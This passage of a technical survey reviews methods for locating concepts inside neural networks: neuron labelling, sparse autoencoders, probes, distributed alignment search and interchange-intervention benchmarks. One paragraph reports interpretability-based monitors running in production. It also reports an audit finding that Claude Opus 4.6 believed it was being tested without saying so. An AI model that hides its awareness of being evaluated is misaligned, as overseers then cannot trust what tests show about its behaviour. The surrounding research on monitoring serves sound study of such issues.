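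Going from locations to labels works better in this example. Suppose a locating method gives a = (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/2 and b = (neuron 1 − neuron 2)/2. Adding the two equations gives neuron 1 = a + b. But this requires a complete list of concepts. If only a were on the list, neuron 1 would look like an imperfect detector for a.

Labels also throw information away, because a labelling method usually keeps only the best match for each component. Suppose two neurons have these scores:

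| | "dog" | "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Neuron B | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Both neurons get the label "wolf", so searching the labels finds no neuron for "dog", while a direct search would find neuron A. Keeping all the scores and looking through the "dog" column would be a direct search.

Direct search has the opposite fault. If it always returns the highest-scoring component, it returns one even for concepts the network does not encode, so some labels based on its results would be false.

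### Labelling neurons from examples

How far real labels fall short depends on how people produce them. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which scores each neuron against each concept by AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Unlike *Network Dissection*, INVERT needs no labels for individual pixels. If a neuron outputs a whole map, INVERT averages it into one number. It then uses a standard significance test to check whether a match could be due to chance.

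INVERT also tries combinations of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, with labels for 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories. There are over a million ways to join two of these 1,473 concepts with "or", so INVERT builds combinations step by step and keeps only the best few at each length.

The label INVERT gives a neuron can depend heavily on the settings. For one neuron in the image classifier ResNet18, it returned "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with a score of 0.96, which covered 0.3% of the pictures. When Bykov and colleagues required a label that covered at least 1% of the pictures, it returned "public transport or motor vehicle, but not car", with a score of 0.82. Both are reasonable descriptions, but someone searching the labels for "truck" would find the neuron only under the first.

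To measure accuracy, Bykov and colleagues labelled the output neurons of image classifiers, where each neuron stands for one known class. INVERT gave the right class for 73.2% of the output neurons in ResNet18 and 86.9% in DenseNet161, compared with about 19% for *Network Dissection* in both. This is a big improvement, but on about the easiest test possible, since every neuron has a single right answer that is among the candidate labels. Even so, a search through ResNet18's labels would miss the right neuron for more than a quarter of the classes.

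### Written descriptions

Language models remove the need for a fixed list of concepts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods in which researchers collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. The answer might be "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". To score a description, researchers give it to another model, which predicts the neuron's activation on each word of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

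By this measure, most of the explanations that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons in 2023 were poor, and only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. Feldhus and Kopf caution that the score depends on how well the second model predicts as well as on the description. They add that language models often write descriptions that are too broad, and that the description can change with the prompt or the model. This makes searching harder, because someone looking for "dog" also has to think of "canines", "pets" and "terriers".

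SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the problem of wording. It takes the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and passes them through CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space, where a picture of a dog lies close to the word "dog". The average position of the pictures becomes the neuron's position. To search for a concept, a user places its name in the same space and takes the nearest neurons. This should work well for neurons that respond to one thing, but if a neuron responds to both lipstick and wild boars, as one in ResNet50 does, the average may not be close to either.

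Some recent work is far more optimistic about labelling neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, but 99–100% are when the model has later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related results on language models from Cammarata's company, Goodfire. In one, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a type of layer called a mixture of experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

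If these results hold up generally, labels for neurons will be much better than they were in 2023. But a given concept still might not have a neuron of its own. For example, both neurons in the two-neuron network are easy to understand, and neither equals *a*.

### Turning directions into a list

A layer has infinitely many directions, so nobody can label them all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a finite list of candidate directions to label instead. If the list is good, the two-way argument applies again, with the SAE's features as the components.

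Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain how the training works. Researchers run a large amount of text through a language model and record the activation vectors x from one layer. The SAE converts each vector into a list of feature activations z, then tries to rebuild the vector from that list. In a common form,

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The list z is usually much longer than x. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the loss small, and leaves the language model unchanged. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector x̂. The second penalises active features, so most features are zero on any one input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Some versions keep the K largest activations and set the others to zero.

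The idea behind the penalty is that a large body of text involves a huge number of concepts, but any one passage involves only a few. Researchers usually label the features afterwards with written descriptions, as they do for neurons. Someone looking for "Golden Gate Bridge" can then search the descriptions and take the direction of the matching feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. A label search therefore works only if the set contains a probe for the concept and someone has labeled that probe correctly.

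### How a dictionary can hide a concept

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on the first letter of a word, a concept with an indisputable definition. They used the language model Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs.

In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found two features for words starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. This is called feature splitting, and it tends to happen as SAEs get larger. They do not consider it a serious problem, since both features are easy to recognise. But a search that stops at the first match will find only part of the concept.

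Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe detected its first letter. Instead, a feature that responds to the word "short" was active. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main feature's was, but its activation was about five times as strong. It therefore contributed about as much of "starts with S" as the main feature did on other words.

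Chanin and colleagues tested this by switching off the "short" feature, which had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching it off had little effect, so the feature had absorbed part of the concept "starts with S".

The sparsity penalty pushes the SAE towards this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, and every direction in the dictionary must also have length 1. The word "short" produces the vector u + v. If each concept has its own feature, both features must have an activation of 1, and the penalty is 2λ. But a single feature with the direction (u + v)/√2 can produce the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would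 contain too much of u. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the solution with the lower penalty.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment. They generated vectors from four features and trained an SAE with room for exactly four. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second occurred only with the first, the SAE's version of the first feature stayed inactive whenever the second was present. Many ordinary concepts are related this way; for example, every poodle is a dog. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

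The label can also be wrong in simpler ways. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French, because the feature does not respond to the French phrase. Another feature detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

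### Label search against direct search

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. This should have made the label search easy.

For each concept, a language model wrote passages that contained it. The direct methods learned from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. The test included difficult passages in which a related word had a different meaning. Wu and colleagues also measured steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes so that the concept appears in its answer. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, fluency and how well it followed the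 instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
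| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

(ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction for detection and steering together. For steering, "asking" means adding an instruction to the prompt.)

The label search did much worse at detection than a simple difference of means. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the labelled examples instead of the descriptions, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap. So the dictionary usually contained a good feature for the concept, but the label search chose a different one. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts. The test may also have been rather easy for any method that used labelled examples, since counting words scored 0.914.

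Choosing a feature that was better at detecting the concept did not improve steering. The problem also occurred outside SAEs, since the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the dictionaries without relying on descriptions. They assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they found the SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then trained a probe on 16 or 128 of them. They compared these probes with five kinds of probe trained on the original activations.

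They mainly asked whether someone who already has the five ordinary methods gains anything from SAEs. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and measured its AUROC on another. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. They chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly.

SAEs brought no average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class was rare. They might have been expected to help most when examples were scarce, because a list of meaningful features could make the right pattern easier to find. When the training data contained incorrect labels, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

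The probes normally used only the activations at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use every word, these beat the ordinary last-word probes on 19.6% of the tasks, up from 2.2%, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every word. SAEs did better on a well-known data set for judging grammar, where one feature that responds to ungrammatical text helped reveal that many of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression revealed this too, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

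### A reply from defenders of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs because it used poor labels. They relabelled the features of Gemma-2-9B's SAEs using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. They took users' tags, such as "baseball", as the concepts. For each feature and tag, they checked how well the share of a post's words that activate the feature predicts whether the post has the tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, filtered out features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

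The score they used is a version of F1:

2·TP / (2·TP + w·FP + FN).

TP is the number of posts that the feature correctly identifies, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. For a tag on 5% of posts, a false alarm counts about 53 times as much as a miss under the paper's settings. This weighting strongly favours features that are active only on their concept, even if they miss many instances of it.

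On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had worked in *AxBench*, but prompting was still better. Filtering features for their effects on the output made little difference, so features that matched a tag well generally also made the model write about that topic.

This is good evidence that accurate labels make SAE features more useful, but weaker evidence that SAEs can locate a given concept. Wu and colleagues started with 500 concepts and had to find a feature for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 pairs that matched best. Their result doesn't help someone who needs a tag outside those 50. The new labels also came from labelled examples, which searching by label was supposed to make unnecessary.

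### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues think both the critics and the defenders of SAEs have a point. They argue that SAEs are much better suited to tasks where the researcher is trying to discover the concept than to detection and steering, where the researcher already knows it.

One example is working out what makes people click on a headline. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, find the features that predict clicks, and then ask a language model to describe those features. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. In the study that Peng and colleagues cite, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model for ideas.

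In another example, a language model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, researchers found active features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it", which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. They confirmed this with interventions. A probe for "rabbit" could have found the same thing, but only if someone had thought to test for that word.

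Mistakes in the dictionary also matter less in such cases. Once researchers have used an SAE to form the hypothesis that a topic attracts clicks, they can label the headlines for that topic and test the hypothesis without the SAE. But when someone uses a feature to detect a concept, the detector misses the concept whenever the feature does.

Peng and colleagues give a reason to expect SAEs to do worse on known concepts. An SAE only approximates the original activations, so it cannot contain more information about a concept than those activations do. The researchers don't rule out that better SAEs will become competitive, and they acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important. Someone who wants to make a model less sycophantic, for example, already knows which concept to look for.

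This distinction weakens the two-way argument considerably. A labelled dictionary is worth building to find out which of many concepts matter. But the *AxBench* results suggest that a difference of means locates one particular concept more accurately and with less compute, even with only 144 labelled examples.

### Translating activations instead of labelling parts

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour, which goes beyond a complete set of labels. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors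 in production based on tools that do this translation, although the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translation tools. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being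 tested but did not say so. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

Each of these descriptions describes the activations on one input, whereas a label describes a component across all inputs. Searching many descriptions for "dog" could show which inputs the concept appears on in a layer, but not which direction encodes it.

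Another tool may come closer to providing a location. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map for each layer to list words for the concepts that a model represents there. If each word's score is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, the weights are a direction for that word, so a tool for reading activations also locates any concept with a one-word name. It would not directly provide a direction for "false statement", because no single word names that concept.

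## The view that a location must be proved by intervention

A probe, a difference of means or a Jacobian lens can give a direction for a concept that the network does not use. In the two-neuron network, adding 1 to both neurons pushes the activations along the direction for a, but the output stays at 2b.

Researchers in causal abstraction, which studies when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network, do not accept such a direction as the location of a concept. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start with a hypothetical algorithm whose variables stand for concepts, and match each variable to a part of the network. The match holds only if changing that part affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's.

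This makes locating depend on explaining, because the test needs a prediction. To test a location for b in the two-neuron network, a researcher has to predict that the output should be twice b. But the prediction can be much less than a full explanation. For "French text", predicting that French words will become more likely may be enough. The researcher can also guess the concept's role without knowing anything about the network, since the test will show if the guess was wrong.

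### Removing a concept

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a component to zero or to its average value, as in the experiments with "snow" and "tree" units. If the output changes as expected, the network was using the component.

Ablation can make a network seem to depend on something it doesn't. Switching off neuron 1 in the two-neuron network leaves an output of −(a − b), or b − a, which depends on a even though the intact network's output does not. Normally a raises both neurons equally and its two effects cancel, but ablation removes one of them. Ablation can also miss a component that the network uses, because another component may take over. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, mention evidence that language models have backup components that are mostly inactive until someone ablates the main one. An ablation with no effect therefore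 doesn't prove that the network didn't use the component.

Concept erasure removes a concept from a whole layer. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, researchers train a linear probe for the concept and remove its direction w from every activation vector:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

They then train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe can detect the concept. If the model's predictions barely change, the model was probably not using the concept in that form. Erasing a from the two-neuron network takes one step. Removing the direction (1, 1) turns the activations into (b, −b), and the output is still 2b.

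The direction a probe finds can be a poor one to intervene on. Fabien, then at the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, compared several methods in an Alignment Forum post on how the language model GPT-J represents gender. Using pairs of sentences that differ only in "her" or "his", Fabien combined the part of one sentence's activations along the proposed direction with the rest of the other sentence's activations, then checked whether the model's predictions followed the first sentence. An ordinary probe's direction mostly failed. A direction from RLACE, an erasure method that looks for the direction whose removal most impairs linear classifiers, worked fairly well. A direction found by gradient descent on the test score itself worked slightly better and carried over to French sentences, although all the training sentences were in English.

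Fabien later became less enthusiastic. The trained direction worked much worse with automatically generated sentence pairs, and removing it did not consistently reduce gender bias on benchmarks. The test also needs pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept, which are easy to write for gender but hard for many other concepts.

### Swapping activations

Activation patching replaces activations with others that the model produces on a different input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, someone runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but with the saved activations in that component. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. (A variant called causal tracing is a common way to look for stored facts.)

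An interchange intervention is a swap of this kind with a prediction from an algorithm attached. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). To two decimal places, its two neurons and output are

- neuron 1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
- neuron 2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
- output = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1.8

and a positive output means "true". The network gives the right answer on all four inputs.

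Suppose we hypothesize that neuron 1 carries p. Take p = 0 and q = 1 as the base input, the one to be changed, and p = 1 and q = 1 as the source input, which supplies the new value. If p in the base changes to 1, the algorithm's answer becomes "true". In the network, the base activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activations are (0.60, 1.28). Copying neuron 1 from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), and the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". The hypothesis fails because this doesn't match the algorithm's answer.

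But the network does contain p, along a direction 20 degrees away from neuron 1. If we rotate the axes by that angle, the first coordinate equals p and the second equals q. The base is then (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is (0.60, 1.28) on the original axes. The output is now 0.08, which means "true", matching the algorithm's result.

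One successful swap could be luck, so researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (number of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (number of swaps).

Méloux and colleagues point out that a score of 1 for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and in the algorithm.

The two-neuron network is small enough that we can compute the IIA exactly. The hypothesis is that the algorithm outputs 2b and that some part of the network carries b. The four inputs give 16 pairs of base and source.

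| Part swapped | Pairs with the predicted output | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 6 of 16 | 37.5% |
| Neuron 2 | 6 of 16 | 37.5% |
| Direction (1, 1), which carries a | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Direction (1, −1), which carries b | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Both neurons | 16 of 16 | 100% |

The direction for a scores 50% only because b is the same in half of the pairs, where the right prediction is that nothing changes. An IIA therefore means little unless it is compared with the score a useless swap would get. Another weakness is that IIA doesn't penalise a location for containing too much, unless some of the tests check that other concepts stay the same. In the last row, swapping the whole layer also scores 100%, although it brings a along with b.

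### Learning which direction to swap

In the "p and q" network, the right rotation is known from the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by gradient descent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching on a new set of axes. With a rotation R, a base vector h₁ and a source vector h₂, the new activations are

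h_new = R⁻¹( P·R·h₂ + (I − P)·R·h₁ ),

where P keeps the first k rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I leaves everything unchanged. So k coordinates come from the source, and the others stay as they were in the base. DAS runs the network on from h_new, compares the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's own weights do not change. If k = 1, this is a swap along a single direction v of length 1:

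h_new = h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁) · v) v.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks that receive four objects and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For instance, the correct answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and "false" for A, B, C, C. The hypothesis was that the network first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%, while the best result from searching through groups of neurons was 60%. They also tested a rival algorithm, in which the network stores the identity of the first object and does all the computation at the end. Its IIA was close to 50%, which is chance level. The search located a concept and also gave evidence about which algorithm the network runs.

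In a second experiment, a perfect score was misleading. The model was BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found 256 dimensions in layer 9 that seemed to encode whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues then trained another rotation inside those dimensions and could split them almost perfectly into one part for each word. The layer had stored the two words separately. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the test for "entails" succeeded even though those dimensions had no separate representation of that relation.

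They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour out of random structure. However, it means a high IIA in a very wide layer is weak evidence unless the same search fails on a random network.

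DAS still leaves several choices to the researcher, including the layer and the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. HyperDAS, by Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), automates more of the search by using a second network. This network takes the base and source prompts and a written description of the concept, such as the country a city belongs to. It then selects the words whose activations to swap and generates the subspace to swap there. Once trained, it can locate many concepts, whereas ordinary DAS needs a new rotation for each. But training HyperDAS still requires pairs of prompts and the correct output after each swap, so someone has to specify how the concept should affect the output as well as name it.

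### Can a swap create what it finds?

Makelov and colleagues argue that a subspace swap can have the predicted effect even if the network normally makes no use of that subspace. Their simplest example is a network with one input x and three neurons:

- neuron 1 = x
- neuron 2 = 0
- neuron 3 = x
- output = 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3 = x

Neuron 1 is decodable but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies. Neuron 3 causes all the variation in the output.

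Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping neuron 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. We can also swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines neurons 1 and 2. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5), so by the formula above the result is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as before, although neuron 3 has not changed. The swap transferred part of the difference in neuron 1 to neuron 2, which is normally inactive.

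Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal for which name came first, so swapping this signal should make it answer "John". They ran DAS on the neurons of an MLP (a block of neurons inside a transformer layer) that the earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They also ran it on the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. They measured how much each swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

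| What they swapped | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The block's output weights completely cancel the disconnected part of the MLP direction. Many directions are cancelled this way, because the block has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions. If the MLP direction were a genuine location, removing the disconnected part should make no difference, but it removed most of the effect. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that has no effect on the three attention heads that mainly use the signal, and removing it made little difference. DAS can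 therefore find a real location, and Makelov and colleagues confirmed this one by checking which heads write the signal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these results as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons, and argue that good locations also fail the test. In the three-neuron network, everyone agrees that neuron 3 is the right location. But part of its direction is disconnected from the output too, since raising neuron 3 by 2 and lowering neuron 2 by 1 changes nothing. Removing that part from neuron 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu, Geiger and colleagues calculate that a swap along this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

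This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector unscaled. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the output becomes 5 and neuron 3 passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The test therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network this simple. Makelov and colleagues say that their labels for the three neurons are somewhat artificial, since rotating the layer would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one.

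The results from GPT-2 therefore matter more. Wu, Geiger and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and say they routinely see much higher scores, such as about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that closes almost half the gap is important even if it cannot flip the answer alone. A strict threshold for IIA would have rejected the MLP direction, but it would not have helped in their second experiment, where DAS found directions that did make a model replace one fact with another, such as "Rome" for "Paris". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or swapped the whole block.

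The best evidence for Makelov and colleagues' view is that they found an even more effective direction in GPT-2 after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned information about the order of names. It seems reasonable to call the MLP result an illusion if the claim is that the MLP normally carries the signal, although the swap does change the output.

A useful check is whether a swap produces activations that some input could produce. In the two-neuron network, if the base has only a and the source has only b, swapping b changes the activations from (1, 1) to (2, 0), which the network also produces when both concepts are present. In the three-neuron network, the misleading swap sets neuron 2 to 2, a value that no input produces.

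### Decodable and used in recent models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each of 24 concepts, including Paris, Einstein and freedom, they subtracted the model's mean activation on neutral sentences from its mean activation on sentences about the concept. They then added the resulting direction to the model's activations on unrelated prompts. To pass, the direction for Paris had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the direction for Tokyo had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. The average effect was clearly positive in all 17 models.

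Single neurons did much worse. Forcing the neuron most selective for a concept to a high value damaged the model's text without introducing the concept. Some of the selectivity was also due to chance in the search. In a representative model, selectivity fell to about a third of its original value on new examples, and for several concepts it was lower than what the researchers found for made-up concepts.

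Whether an intervention succeeds also depends on its layer and strength. With a fixed strength and a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the share of concepts that passed varied erratically across five Qwen3 models, from 25% to 88%. When the researchers chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, the share ranged from 71% to 100%. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that an intervention may fail only because it used the wrong layer or strength.

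The audit's most consistent finding involved no intervention. Probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of all 17 models. This shows that a map of the world can be decoded from them, but the audit did not test whether the models use it.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, report strong evidence that a model uses a different kind of concept: relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Llama-3-8B saw 12 examples of one of 34 relations and then a new case. In a corrupted version of the prompt, the examples no longer followed a consistent relation.

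To find the subspace, they measured how the activations in layer 30 vary together with the target outputs and kept the 73 strongest of 4,096 directions. They then copied activations from the normal prompt into the corrupted one.

| Activations copied | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| The 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
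| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |

(With the normal prompt, accuracy was 66.0%.)

Tang and colleagues also replaced the activations for one relation with those for another. The model's answer followed the new relation in 58.8% of cases when they used the learned subspace, but in only 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task. Without a swap, the answer matched the new relation in 2.5% of cases.

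These controls make it very unlikely that an arbitrary set of 73 dimensions would have worked. It is less certain that the subspace encodes the relation itself. Layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the normal and corrupted prompts ask about the same case, so the copied activations might already contain the answer. Fabien treated success in the last layers as a warning sign because a swap there may only exchange one output word for another.

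### Scores on a common benchmark

Researchers used to test each method on their own choice of tasks, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with a track for finding causal variables. Its tasks are multiple-choice questions about the colour of objects, school science questions, two-digit addition, the task with Mary and John, and questions about a city's country, continent and language. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model does every task.

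For the multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model first computes the right answer's position in the list and then retrieves the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is first in the base and fourth in the source, and the source uses different letters. If a swap transfers the position, the model should give the fourth letter in the base, whereas if it transfers the letter, the model should give the letter of the source's right answer. The hypothesized algorithm treats the step from the question to the position as a lookup table, so testing it doesn't require explaining how the model computes the position.

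Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with selected neurons, selected SAE features, and the whole activation vector. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 averaged over layers, with the best layer's IIA in brackets.

| Concept | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer (colours) | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the answer (colours) | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
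| Position of the answer (science) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carrying the one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best overall, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its directions from the algorithm's predictions. Its lead over plain neurons was often modest, and on the task with Mary and John, which uses a different score, the two were almost equal for the position of the name. The SAE features did no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues chose these features by training a selection on the swaps, so poor written descriptions cannot explain the result. For these concepts, the problem seems to lie in the SAEs' dictionaries as well as their labels.

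The scores for the whole vector illustrate the problem of locations that contain too much. Swapping the whole vector in the best layer transfers the answer's letter perfectly but does badly on cities, where half of the tests are about a property that should stay the same.

A competition later in 2025 used the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the track, with two versions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. On Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the average IIA from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. The other version raised the score for the position of the answer in the colour questions from 77 to 81.

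Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods may be flexible enough to find variables that the model doesn't contain, and cite a proof that sufficiently unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to a network. Powerful probes have a similar problem, because they can learn a task themselves. The simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither has had a check comparable to Hewitt and Liang's random tags.

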